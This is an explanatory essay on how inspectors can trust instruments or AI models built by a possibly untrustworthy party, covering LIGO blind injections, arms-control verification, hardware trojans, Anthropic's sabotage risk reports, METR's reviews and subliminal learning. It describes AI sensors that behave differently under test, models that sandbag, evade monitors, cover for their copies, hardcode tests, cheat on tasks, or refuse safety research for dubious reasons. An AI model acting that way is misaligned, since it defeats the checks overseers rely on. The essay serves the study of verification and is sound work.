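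A sensor with a processor could behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a metal plate, whose shape stays the same. A deadweight tester raises the pressure in neat steps, holds each one for a minute or so, and produces none of the vibration that pumps cause. Software could recognise this pattern and report accurate values until it ended. The sensor's error would then differ between calibration and use, and nobody could calculate the error in use from the calibration results.

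The fault in the AI's sensor at the plant is easier to detect because the sensor averages all the time, so a single quick pulse from a trusted source would expose it. But an inspector who suspects the designer can't assume that a fault will be so consistent, and needs a test that neither the sensor nor the people who analyse its data can distinguish from normal operation. In such a test, called a blind challenge, someone applies an input with a known answer without announcing it and checks whether the final analysis gives that answer.

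### LIGO's secret signal

Physicists carried out the best-known blind challenge in 2010, before anyone had directly detected gravitational waves. These are tiny ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for them by using lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. Its scientists and those of Virgo, a similar observatory in Italy, wanted to know whether they would recognise a real signal.

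The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes how the analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly add false signals. There might be one, several or none, and the answer would stay in an envelope until the analysis was complete.

On 16 September 2010 scientists detected a strong signal that their colleagues had secretly created. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. The scientists on duty recognised it at once and alerted astronomers, who turned their telescopes towards the apparent source. Over the following months, hundreds of people looked for an explanation other than an astronomical source. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence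 was good enough. They learned where the signal had come from on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope in front of 300 people.

The false signals tested the equipment as well as the analysts. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) describes how the team injected signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, so that each signal passed through the detector, the recording system and the analysis software as one from a real wave would. Adding a false signal to the recorded data would have tested only the software.

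The analysts found the signal but thought it looked like two black holes, whereas their colleagues had simulated a black hole and a neutron star, in a different part of the sky. Within hours they traced both errors to the software that had created the signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a wrong sign in the signal for one detector. Inspectors who run a blind challenge therefore need a separate record of what they actually applied. LIGO's later equipment provides one. It pushes a mirror with a laser beam and measures the reflected light to check the push (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*).

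Matthew Evans, a LIGO physicist, points out in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain* that LIGO's blind injections were "only blind by convention", because any member of the collaboration who broke the rules could find the evidence. That was good enough for scientists who wanted to test themselves, but a suspect AI with access to the plant's computers might look up the inspector's schedule or notice that a command had gone to the test equipment.

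A physical challenge helps. Evans compared two false signals that LIGO staff had made to resemble the first gravitational wave detected, in September 2015. Staff sent one through the detector's digital control system, where it left a clear mismatch between expected and recorded values. They made the other by pushing the mirror with light. The control system's records then looked as they would for a real wave, and only the separate monitor on the laser showed the push. An inspector should likewise apply the challenge by hand, outside the AI's systems, and keep the record on separate equipment.

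Blind challenges can also lead people to mistake a real signal for a test. When the real wave arrived in 2015, many of the scientists who knew about it assumed that it was another fake, and Evans had to check 30 recorded signals to help rule that out. LIGO made no blind injections during that observing run, and in 2016 Biwer and colleagues reported no plans for more. At a chemical plant, an operator who mistook a dangerous pressure for a test could get people killed, so operators would have to treat every alarm as real, as LIGO's scientists did in 2010.

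### A blind challenge at the plant

The plant's inspector could connect a small piston to the pipe that leads to the AI's sensor, and close a valve between the sensor and the reactor. A trusted gauge would measure the reactor's pressure during the test. The inspector would use the piston to imitate ordinary fluctuations around 9.5 bar and then, at a time nobody else knew, briefly raise the pressure to 10.6 bar. If the sensor, the recorder and the analysis script were all working, the report would show a maximum of 10.6 bar.

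This test finds the fault only if the pulses are short enough. The sensor averages pressure over half-second periods, so a pulse to 10.6 bar must fill at least 0.23 seconds of one period to bring the average above 10 bar. If the inspector used only pulses of a second or longer, the sensor would report 10.6 bar every time and pass. With pulses of a fifth of a second, it would never show more than 9.94 bar. The inspector should therefore base the pulse lengths on what could damage the vessel, not on the sensor's data sheet, which the AI may have written.

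Random challenges are good at finding common faults but tend to miss rare ones, and a designer who wanted to hide a fault would make it appear only under rare conditions. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of the possible challenges, the chance that *n* random challenges all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 60 challenges, an inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one challenge in 20. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%.

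### Equipment from the inspected party

Nuclear arms control is probably the closest precedent for the plant's problem. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a nuclear warhead, but the measurement would also reveal secrets about the design. The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, may therefore insist on supplying the equipment. An information barrier hides the measurement and shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light.

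*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) discusses one such case, in which Russia was going to store plutonium from weapons at Mayak and the United States was going to check it with equipment Russia had built. Geelhood and colleagues argued that if the Americans couldn't establish that the equipment was credible, it would be cheaper just to believe Russia's declarations about the plutonium. Similarly, an inspector at the plant who has to rely on the AI's assurance that the sensor works might as well rely on the AI's own report of the pressure.

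Inspectors particularly fear a hidden switch that makes the equipment work correctly during tests and give false results in use. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that performance testing will not detect one. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (Pitts, 2009) compares the resulting fraud to a shell game, because the host can present a fake item, get a pass and keep the real one. It proposes challenge measurements to find the switch.

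Such a challenge is difficult to make blind. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that the test object would have to contain kilograms of nuclear material and the test would take place in the host's building. They found it hard to imagine how anyone could put the object into the equipment without the host knowing which object it was. A blind test is easier for the plant's inspector because a piston is cheap and small enough to carry in a bag.

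Inspectors who bring their own equipment have a similar problem. Under the New START treaty, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. The host also stored the equipment between uses.

MacArthur and colleagues recommend that the two countries in a treaty design the inspection equipment together. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any element that the other doesn't fully understand. They assume that both countries want the agreement to succeed. In most treaties, the country being inspected will later inspect the other, which discourages cheating, but an AI that designs a sensor has no such deterrent.

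Britain and Norway have tried designing a sensor together. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a portable device that checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade and shows only a pass or a fail. The two countries tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014.

In an earlier exercise, Norwegians acting as inspectors visited a British site where they might have used a detector of this kind. They learned so little about the building and the containers that they couldn't rule out that the host could "spoof" the measurement. Even a trustworthy instrument can give a false result if the suspect controls its surroundings. At the plant, for example, the AI might have designed the pipe between the reactor and the sensor. A narrow section in that pipe would smooth out brief spikes before they reached any instrument,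 including the inspector's old mechanical gauge, so the gauge needs its own connection to the reactor.

### Taking some of the copies apart

Inspectors who can't examine the equipment they will use can test copies of it instead. In MacArthur and colleagues' proposed procedure, the host approves several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one at random for the inspection and take one or more others home to test in any way they like. Altering any copy is risky for the host, who doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

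Suppose the host supplies ten units and has altered three of them. The inspectors take four apart. The chance that all four are clean is:

7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 = 1/6

They therefore have a 5 in 6 chance of finding an altered unit. If they find none, they draw one of the remaining six to use.

| Units altered, out of 10 | Inspectors find one | An altered unit goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
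| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10, if inspectors can recognise the change | 100% | 0% |
| 10, if they can't | 0% | 100% |

A cheating host does best by altering two units, and even then it is six times as likely to get caught as to succeed. The method is cheap and works well, provided the inspectors keep watch over the units they choose and can recognize an alteration.

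That last condition doesn't hold at the plant. The AI designed all ten sensors, rather than altering three of them, and every one averages its readings over half a second. The inspectors could take apart all ten and find that each matched the drawings. Taking apart more copies doesn't help with a design flaw, since anyone who doesn't recognise it in one copy will probably miss it in the next.

### Repeating a secret sequence of settings

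A test that compares an instrument with its own earlier behaviour has the same limitation. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on a radiation detector. Before handing the detector to the host, the inspector runs it through a secret sequence of random settings and records the results. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences.

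Radiation counts vary by chance, so two honest runs never match exactly. For each measurement, Vavrek and colleagues compared the counts in 1,024 energy channels. If a channel had *p* counts in one run and *p*′ in the other, they calculated:

(*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′)

They then averaged this over all the channels. Chance alone gives an average of about 1. In a channel with about 1,000 counts, a typical random difference of 45 contributes about 1, but a change from 1,000 to 1,100 contributes nearly 5.

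To simulate a cheating host, the researchers wrote code that duplicated 10% of the detections between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. A host could then remove 10% of a weapon's nuclear material without changing the reading. They hid the code in a general-purpose library, so checking the detector's own source code would not have revealed it. But the secret sequence also varied the computer's clock, which triggered the hidden code. In the repeat run, 38 of the 100 measurements exceeded the alarm threshold, compared with none for an unaltered detector.

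Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer attack could escape detection. They tested the detector with caesium, so code that reacted only to weapons material would have stayed inactive, just as the high emissions of Volkswagen's cars didn't appear in the laboratory. They suggest testing with uranium or plutonium, although this would be harder to arrange.

The larger difficulty with an AI-designed sensor is that the comparison needs a first run on an instrument the inspector already trusts. If the sensor was flawed from the start, both runs will contain the flaw and the results will match. The plant could use the method to check that nobody had changed a sensor since its approval, but not to decide whether to approve it.

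### Hidden changes in chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit. It usually has a trigger, such as a particular number arriving at an input, and an effect that the trigger sets off. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a single 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need almost 585 years to try them all.

Arms-control specialists therefore try to stop altered chips from reaching the equipment. Tolk recommends buying parts and compilers anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. Inspectors can then use X-rays and microscopes to compare the chips with a "golden copy" from a trusted source. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes supplying the electronics separately from the software built into them. These measures help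 against someone who alters a chip after its design is complete, but if a suspect AI designed the chip, the golden copy will also contain any trojan the AI put in the design.

### Processors from before the motive

Another way to get a trustworthy chip is to use one made before anyone had a reason to tamper with it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions.

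Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting the 6502 microprocessor. The chip is so limited that hiding a back door in it, or in software that runs on it, would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s built in a flaw to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed since. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit, and one project rebuilt it from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best understood microprocessor.

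The old computer was fast enough. Its program took up about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement took two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser used one radioactive source to represent a genuine warhead and added a weak second source to represent a fake. They measured each setup 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate.

This is a strong argument for the processor, but not for the whole device. Kütt and Glaser designed two new circuit boards to connect the radiation detector, and one holds a ready-made high-voltage module, which they say others could replace with simpler parts. Manufacturers also still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to check that a chip really is old. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm the parts' age or origin, and to compare chips with the original design by X-ray.

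An AI could exploit a known gap in an older verifier or an old pressure gauge. With a gauge, it could learn from the manufacturer's data how quickly the needle moves, then operate the valves so that each pressure spike ends before the needle responds. The inspector should also test the gauge with short pulses, and should not tell the AI which model the plant has chosen.

### Detectors that people can't fully explain

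AI has already designed instruments that experts struggle to understand. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program called Urania to look for better versions of LIGO. The program adjusted the properties of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters in a grid. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that outperformed a planned successor to LIGO in simulation, even after the researchers had optimised that successor for the same task.

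Krenn and colleagues worked out in detail how three of the designs function. They accepted half the sensitivity in one of them to make it simpler. When *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reported that many of the program's techniques were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

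Urania is an optimisation program that adjusts numbers to improve a score. Nobody suspects it of hiding anything, and the researchers have published all 50 designs, but it still produced instruments tailored to their test. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies across the range they cared about. When they used fewer, the program found designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. Such a detector would have scored very well but been nearly useless between the tested frequencies.

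The main search also did not count thermal noise, and the simplified designs had far too much of it. The researchers had to optimise them again with a minimum distance of 5 metres between mirrors instead of 10 centimetres. The plant's sensor could have acquired its fault just as innocently. If engineers ask for the quietest possible signal and never score the sensor on brief spikes, a design that averages over half a second will score well.

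Choosing test points at random after the design is final would expose the narrow resonances. If they covered 1% of the range, a random test frequency would fall outside them 99% of the time. Random test points would not have revealed the thermal noise, because the simulation that scored the designs didn't include it at any frequency. Someone had to understand the detector well enough to know that the simulation should have included thermal noise.

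Computer-generated designs can still be easy to understand. Krenn and Champion (2026) describe Theseus, a program that represents quantum physics experiments as simple graphs and removes every unnecessary part. They say that people can usually understand its solutions immediately. They treat understanding as the ability to apply an idea to a new situation without doing the full calculation.

The plant could use the inspector's pulse to test its own engineers. Before the inspector applies it, an engineer who claims to understand the sensor should predict the reading. An engineer who expects 10.6 bar and sees 9.94 has found either a fault or a gap in their understanding, and the plant shouldn't use the sensor until someone knows which. This works even if every copy has the same flaw, because the reading is compared with a person's prediction, not with another copy's reading.

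A stricter plant would adopt the arms-control rule against black boxes and reject any part its engineers couldn't explain. For a gravitational-wave observatory, that could mean giving up half the sensitivity of a new design. The plant would lose much less, since manufacturers were selling simple, fast and well-understood pressure sensors long before AI could design one.

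## Can an instrument's own record, or an older model, vouch for it?

Suppose the plant installs the AI's pressure sensor anyway and runs it for a year. The log now holds about 63 million half-second averages, none above 10 bar, and the owner offers it to the inspector as proof that the sensor is accurate. But the log contains only what the sensor reported, so a sensor that hid every spike would also have produced a log with no reading above 10 bar.

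### The driver who trusted her fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described the same mistake in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it works. Each time she sees it read "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions she decides that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank.

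Each step seems acceptable on its own. The gauge in Vogel's story does work. According to a theory called reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, so Roxanne knows that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, and generalising from many cases is ordinary good practice. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she now knows the gauge is reliable, although she has done nothing to check it. Vogel took this as an objection to the theory.

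Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that knowledge also looks too easy under any other theory that lets people learn from a source before they know that the source is reliable. If people needed proof of reliability first, knowledge would seem impossible, because that proof would have to come from another source, which would need proof in turn, and nobody could ever begin.

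In *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Michael Titelbaum faulted Roxanne's procedure as a "no-lose" investigation. It could support the gauge's reliability but never count against it, because Roxanne records an agreement whatever the gauge reads. Jonathan Weisberg reached a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010). Roughly, intermediate steps can't give Roxanne's conclusion more support than her original evidence gave it.

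Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, makes this precise:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | reliable) / P(result | faulty)

Roxanne is certain to record an agreement whether or not the gauge is faulty, so the fraction is 1. If she starts 60% confident in the gauge, a thousand agreements leave her at 60%. Suppose she used a dipstick instead, and a faulty gauge would match it by luck half the time. Five independent matches would multiply her odds by 32 and raise her confidence to 98%.

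Roxanne's readings do have some value. If the gauge still read "full" after 300 miles, she would know something was wrong, because she knows cars burn fuel. The plant's engineers could likewise check their log against the heater settings and feed rates. An instrument's record can be evidence that it works if something outside the instrument could have contradicted the record.

The inspector can therefore ask whether a procedure could have revealed a problem, but has to ask it about a particular fault. If the plant runs for a year without the vessel bursting, that is evidence that the pressure wasn't regularly reaching 30 bar, since people would have noticed an explosion. It is no evidence about whether the pressure reached 10.6 bar for a fifth of a second, since that might only weaken the metal.

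### Thermometers before there was a standard

People did make a first good instrument, although Cohen's dilemma suggests that nobody could have. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how they did it for temperature.

Early investigators of temperature began with touch, which is good enough to establish that boiling water is hotter than ice and that some liquids expand as they get warmer. That allowed them to build thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature without giving numbers. Thermoscopes were more consistent than touch and could be used to correct it. If someone takes one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, and puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process, in which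 each stage starts from the one before but can correct it.

Putting numbers on temperature was harder. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an experimenter would need to already know the true temperatures in between, which the thermometer is supposed to measure.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing to know the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same type agreed when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities. The test revealed a flaw in mercury thermometers without a standard, much as the three-plate method can expose an uneven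 plate without a flat one to copy.

Chang acknowledges that this agreement doesn't prove the readings are true, because every air thermometer could share an error. The test was valuable because Regnault deliberately varied things that might cause errors. Ten identical copies of the plant's sensor would agree even if they shared an error. But if the engineers set one copy to average over a twentieth of a second and left another at half a second, the first would read 10.6 bar during a spike and the second 9.94.

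### The experimenters' regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a good detector to find out whether the waves exist, but they judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, and they don't know the right result until they know whether the waves exist. Collins concluded that the evidence alone could not have ended the dispute, and that scientists also relied on reputation and persuasion.

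Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy, which the detectors picked up. Weber objected that real waves might have a different form, and that his method of analysis was better at finding them. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing.

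Weber's method also gave a positive result where there should have been none. He reported signals that reached his detector and another group's at the same moment, but the two sets of records turned out to use clocks about four hours apart. A real wave would have reached both detectors almost simultaneously.

Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, since the critics had good reasons that didn't depend on knowing whether the waves existed. But Collins's objection to calibration is still useful. Calibration assumes that the artificial signal is similar enough to the real one, which would be false if an inspector tested the plant's sensor only with one-second pulses.

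### What Anthropic infers from earlier models

AI developers must decide how far to trust the models that help them test other models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low. Its appendix "Basis for Trust in Automated Evaluation and Monitoring Tools" covers the Claude models that ran or scored the tests.

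In that one-paragraph appendix, Anthropic (2025) said it had used an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, either as the only evaluator or as one of several. The company trusted the evaluators mainly because of dozens of hours of human review. It added that Sonnet 3.7 had behaved as expected in real use, which gave "some assurance" that the model hadn't subtly sabotaged the evaluations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats the paragraph almost word for word, but the model under examination is now Opus 4.6, and the evaluators are Opus 4.5 and earlier models.

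In both reports the paragraph belongs to a broader argument from continuity. For Opus 4.6, it runs as follows:

1. If Opus 4.5 or an earlier model had consistently pursued dangerous goals, its wide use would probably have produced warning signs.
2. Anthropic saw no such signs.
3. Its training methods therefore tend to produce models without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability.
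5. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have such goals.

Opus 4.5's good record is thus evidence about how Opus 4.6 will behave and also evidence that Opus 4.5 graded Opus 4.6 honestly. If the record were misleading, both inferences would fail.

Anthropic acknowledges that the argument can't show in advance that all future models are safe, because it requires a similar, nearly as capable predecessor that people have watched closely. The argument could also fail if someone poisoned the training data of a model that was otherwise just like its predecessor. And a model might decide that it couldn't risk getting caught and behave perfectly for many months after release, in which case its record would prove little. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to have reached that point without earlier, clumsier failures that would have given a warning.

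### Would anyone have noticed?

Anthropic is in a better position than Roxanne, because customers and outside researchers see what its models do and can complain. Sonnet 3.7, for instance, became known for "test hardcoding", or writing code that passes a programmer's tests without solving the problem. Anthropic says such problems generally also showed up in its own testing before release. But the UK's AI Security Institute found a problem Anthropic had missed, which was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons.

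Deployment can therefore reveal a model's faults, but most easily in the tasks customers ask it to do. Customers rarely ask Opus 4.5 to decide whether its successor is safe. If it graded its successor leniently and everything else honestly, years of satisfied customers would not reveal the problem, so a good deployment record is very weak evidence that the model lacks this fault.

Human review is better evidence, and Anthropic gives it more weight. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important scoring systems. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by searching for particular words, or in other ways that didn't depend on the model's scores. They didn't find many important cases that the graders had missed, and they found no sign of deliberate tampering. However, they read only a handful of transcripts for one test of covert sabotage.

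The chance of catching a faulty grader this way depends on how many transcripts they picked at random. If they read 80, a grader that wrongly cleared one transcript in a hundred would escape detection about 45% of the time. Reading would be more likely to expose a careless grader than one that made an exception only for rare, important cases.

Anthropic has also tested its tools on models and transcripts with known problems, which is calibration of the kind Franklin defended:

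| Tool | Known problem | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Older models instructed to behave oddly | 7 of 10 |
| Automated audit | Sonnet 4 variants trained to be subtly misaligned | 4 of 4 |
| Human with an auditing agent | Sonnet 4.5 variants trained to sabotage Anthropic | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.5 as a monitor | Artificial transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% of 187 |
| Opus 4.5 as a monitor | Real transcripts edited to include an attack | 5 of 5 |

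These tests could reveal problems, and one did. The audit missed three odd behaviours, including a model quietly putting too little effort into research. This is easy to mistake for a lack of ability, and it is one of the ways Anthropic fears a model could do serious harm.

Collins's objection applies to the successes. Anthropic had not trained the three saboteurs to conceal their actions, and the subtly misaligned models were weaker than Opus 4.6. The edited real transcripts are the most realistic signals in the table, but there were only five. A monitor that caught 55% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching all five.

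### What an older grader adds

In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to monitor another copy of itself and staged situations in which a misaligned model might overlook bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing worrying in the results, most of which were graded by Opus 4.5.

Using Opus 4.5 as the grader meant that Opus 4.6 could fail the test. A model that covered up for its copy as a monitor might do so again as the grader, and then the test could never have failed it. Opus 4.5 also has a public record, and it was finished before Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 had no part in building it.

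The arrangement protects much less well against a mistake that both models make, or a trick that only the newer model is capable of. Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 to supervise a sample of the staff's work with Claude Code, to review proposed code changes, and to score each of the training tasks for Opus 4.6 on whether it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18 out of 100, though the scoring failed to run on a few. A single flaw in Opus 4.5 could therefore have affected the training, testing and monitoring of its successor.

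### METR's doubts

In one of its two reviews of Anthropic's argument, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, partly because of experience with previous models. But it wanted Anthropic to specify how much of its case depended on continuity with those models and how much on test results. It also pointed out that a misaligned model might have a reason to hide its abilities, because this could mislead researchers about the long-term trend while the model waited for better opportunities. An argument from continuity is weak if models can distort the trend it relies on.

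METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR agreed that models trained by Anthropic's current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. But after seeing confidential details of how the training had changed since Opus 4.5 and running its own tests, it thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue because it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

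METR objected more seriously to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, marking its agreement as "uncertain". It thought the evidence as a whole didn't strongly support the claim, partly because models could probably tell that the staged situations were artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5, though METR cautioned that the comparison wasn't rigorous.

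Some of METR's early results cast doubt on the older model too. When METR turned off written reasoning, Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently. This makes it harder to argue that Opus 4.5 was incapable of grading dishonestly, though it doesn't show that it did. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews, with people checking their judgements.

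METR would have been less confident in its overall verdict of very low risk if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So METR also relied on a deployment record, but that record was for Opus 4.6, the model under review.

The review itself could have been a test Anthropic couldn't lose, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and so keep unfavorable findings from outsiders. The published review contains plenty of criticism, and METR reports that Anthropic's checks led to only one change, a vaguer wording of a minor issue. Even so, readers can't put much weight on the absence of a damning review unless the reviewer was free to publish one. METR hopes to limit future vetoes to redactions of sensitive information.

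### How the argument changed during 2026

The argument from continuity depends on small steps. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic made the argument falsifiable by listing in advance developments that would call its conclusions into question. One was a new model trained with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, as the last widely used model the report covered.

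In April 2026 Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. The company still thought the models were alike in the ways that mattered most for their goals, but it redacted some of the details.

The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It begins from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. In February the equivalent claim was the third of four, and it was the one METR was uncertain about. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

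The argument from continuity also depends on the opening claim, because an earlier model's clean record means little if that model could have hidden its misbehaviour. It is better to state this dependence openly, but the dependence makes the evidence for the claim much more important. That evidence comes largely from tests of how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down or disguise what they are doing. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but, as with Opus 4.6, doubts that the tests would show it if the claim were false.

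These tests can still reveal some problems. In one of them, a model has to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than recent models. A test like this can reveal that a model is becoming good at deception, but it might not reveal a model that is already good enough to fake a low score. Anthropic therefore needs models to improve gradually, so that it can detect growing skill at deception before a model is able to hide it.

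The August report also shows how a model can end up with a more limited track record. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but has no plans to release it. If Anthropic later relied on Model 2 to evaluate a successor, it could draw on its staff's experience with the model but not on reports from the public. Anthropic's internal checks have also missed problems, including the test models' unintended internet access.

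### Ten hand-overs

When one model vouches for the next, and that model vouches for the one after, small doubts accumulate. Suppose a developer is 98% sure that each hand-over is sound, given that all the earlier ones were. The probability that ten in a row are sound is:

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

There is an 18% chance that at least one hand-over failed, although each seemed almost certain at the time.

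| Confidence in each hand-over | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Anthropic's main models went through five hand-overs in less than a year and a half, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5. The 98% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. It probably varies, since a large jump in ability makes a hand-over less certain.

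The calculation is too pessimistic if the doubts about each hand-over aren't independent. Suppose the 2% is the chance that the whole method is wrong. If the method is right, every hand-over is sound, so the developer can still be 98% sure after ten of them. The calculation is also too pessimistic if people can find and repair failures. An outside check that caught four failures in five would reduce the chance of an undetected failure from 2% to 0.4% per hand-over, and the chance that all ten hand-overs are sound would then be 96%.

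Besides using the chain, Anthropic examines each new model directly, and human reviewers read some of the results. To the extent that this evidence doesn't depend on older models, it restarts the count. The 82% applies to a developer who stops looking for new evidence and trusts each model because the last one approved it.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also pass on more than its approval when another model learns from text it has written.

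In their best-known experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and threw out any answer that contained anything else. They took a copy of the same model without the instruction, the "student", and trained it on 10,000 of these lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction didn't have this effect.

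Harmful traits spread too. The researchers took a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Some of the misaligned answers recommended violence.

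The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the models that developers then train further. An exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights. This suggests that the lists don't contain a message that every reader could decode.

A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical result explains why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change, *d*. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

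*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it. This is true whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. The result no longer holds if the two models start from different weights, because the same change can then have a different effect in each.

Later research found that the effect is real but fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced much of it to a few places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. Students trained without these places largely failed to pick up the trait. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were also usually enough to suppress the effect. A developer who mixed data from many sources would probably weaken it.

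The findings matter for Anthropic's argument because its models learn from earlier ones. The February Risk Report discloses in a footnote that Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models early in its training, and that those models had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic mentions this because some of the earliest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. If that habit was passed down, both the new model and the older model that graded it might have it.

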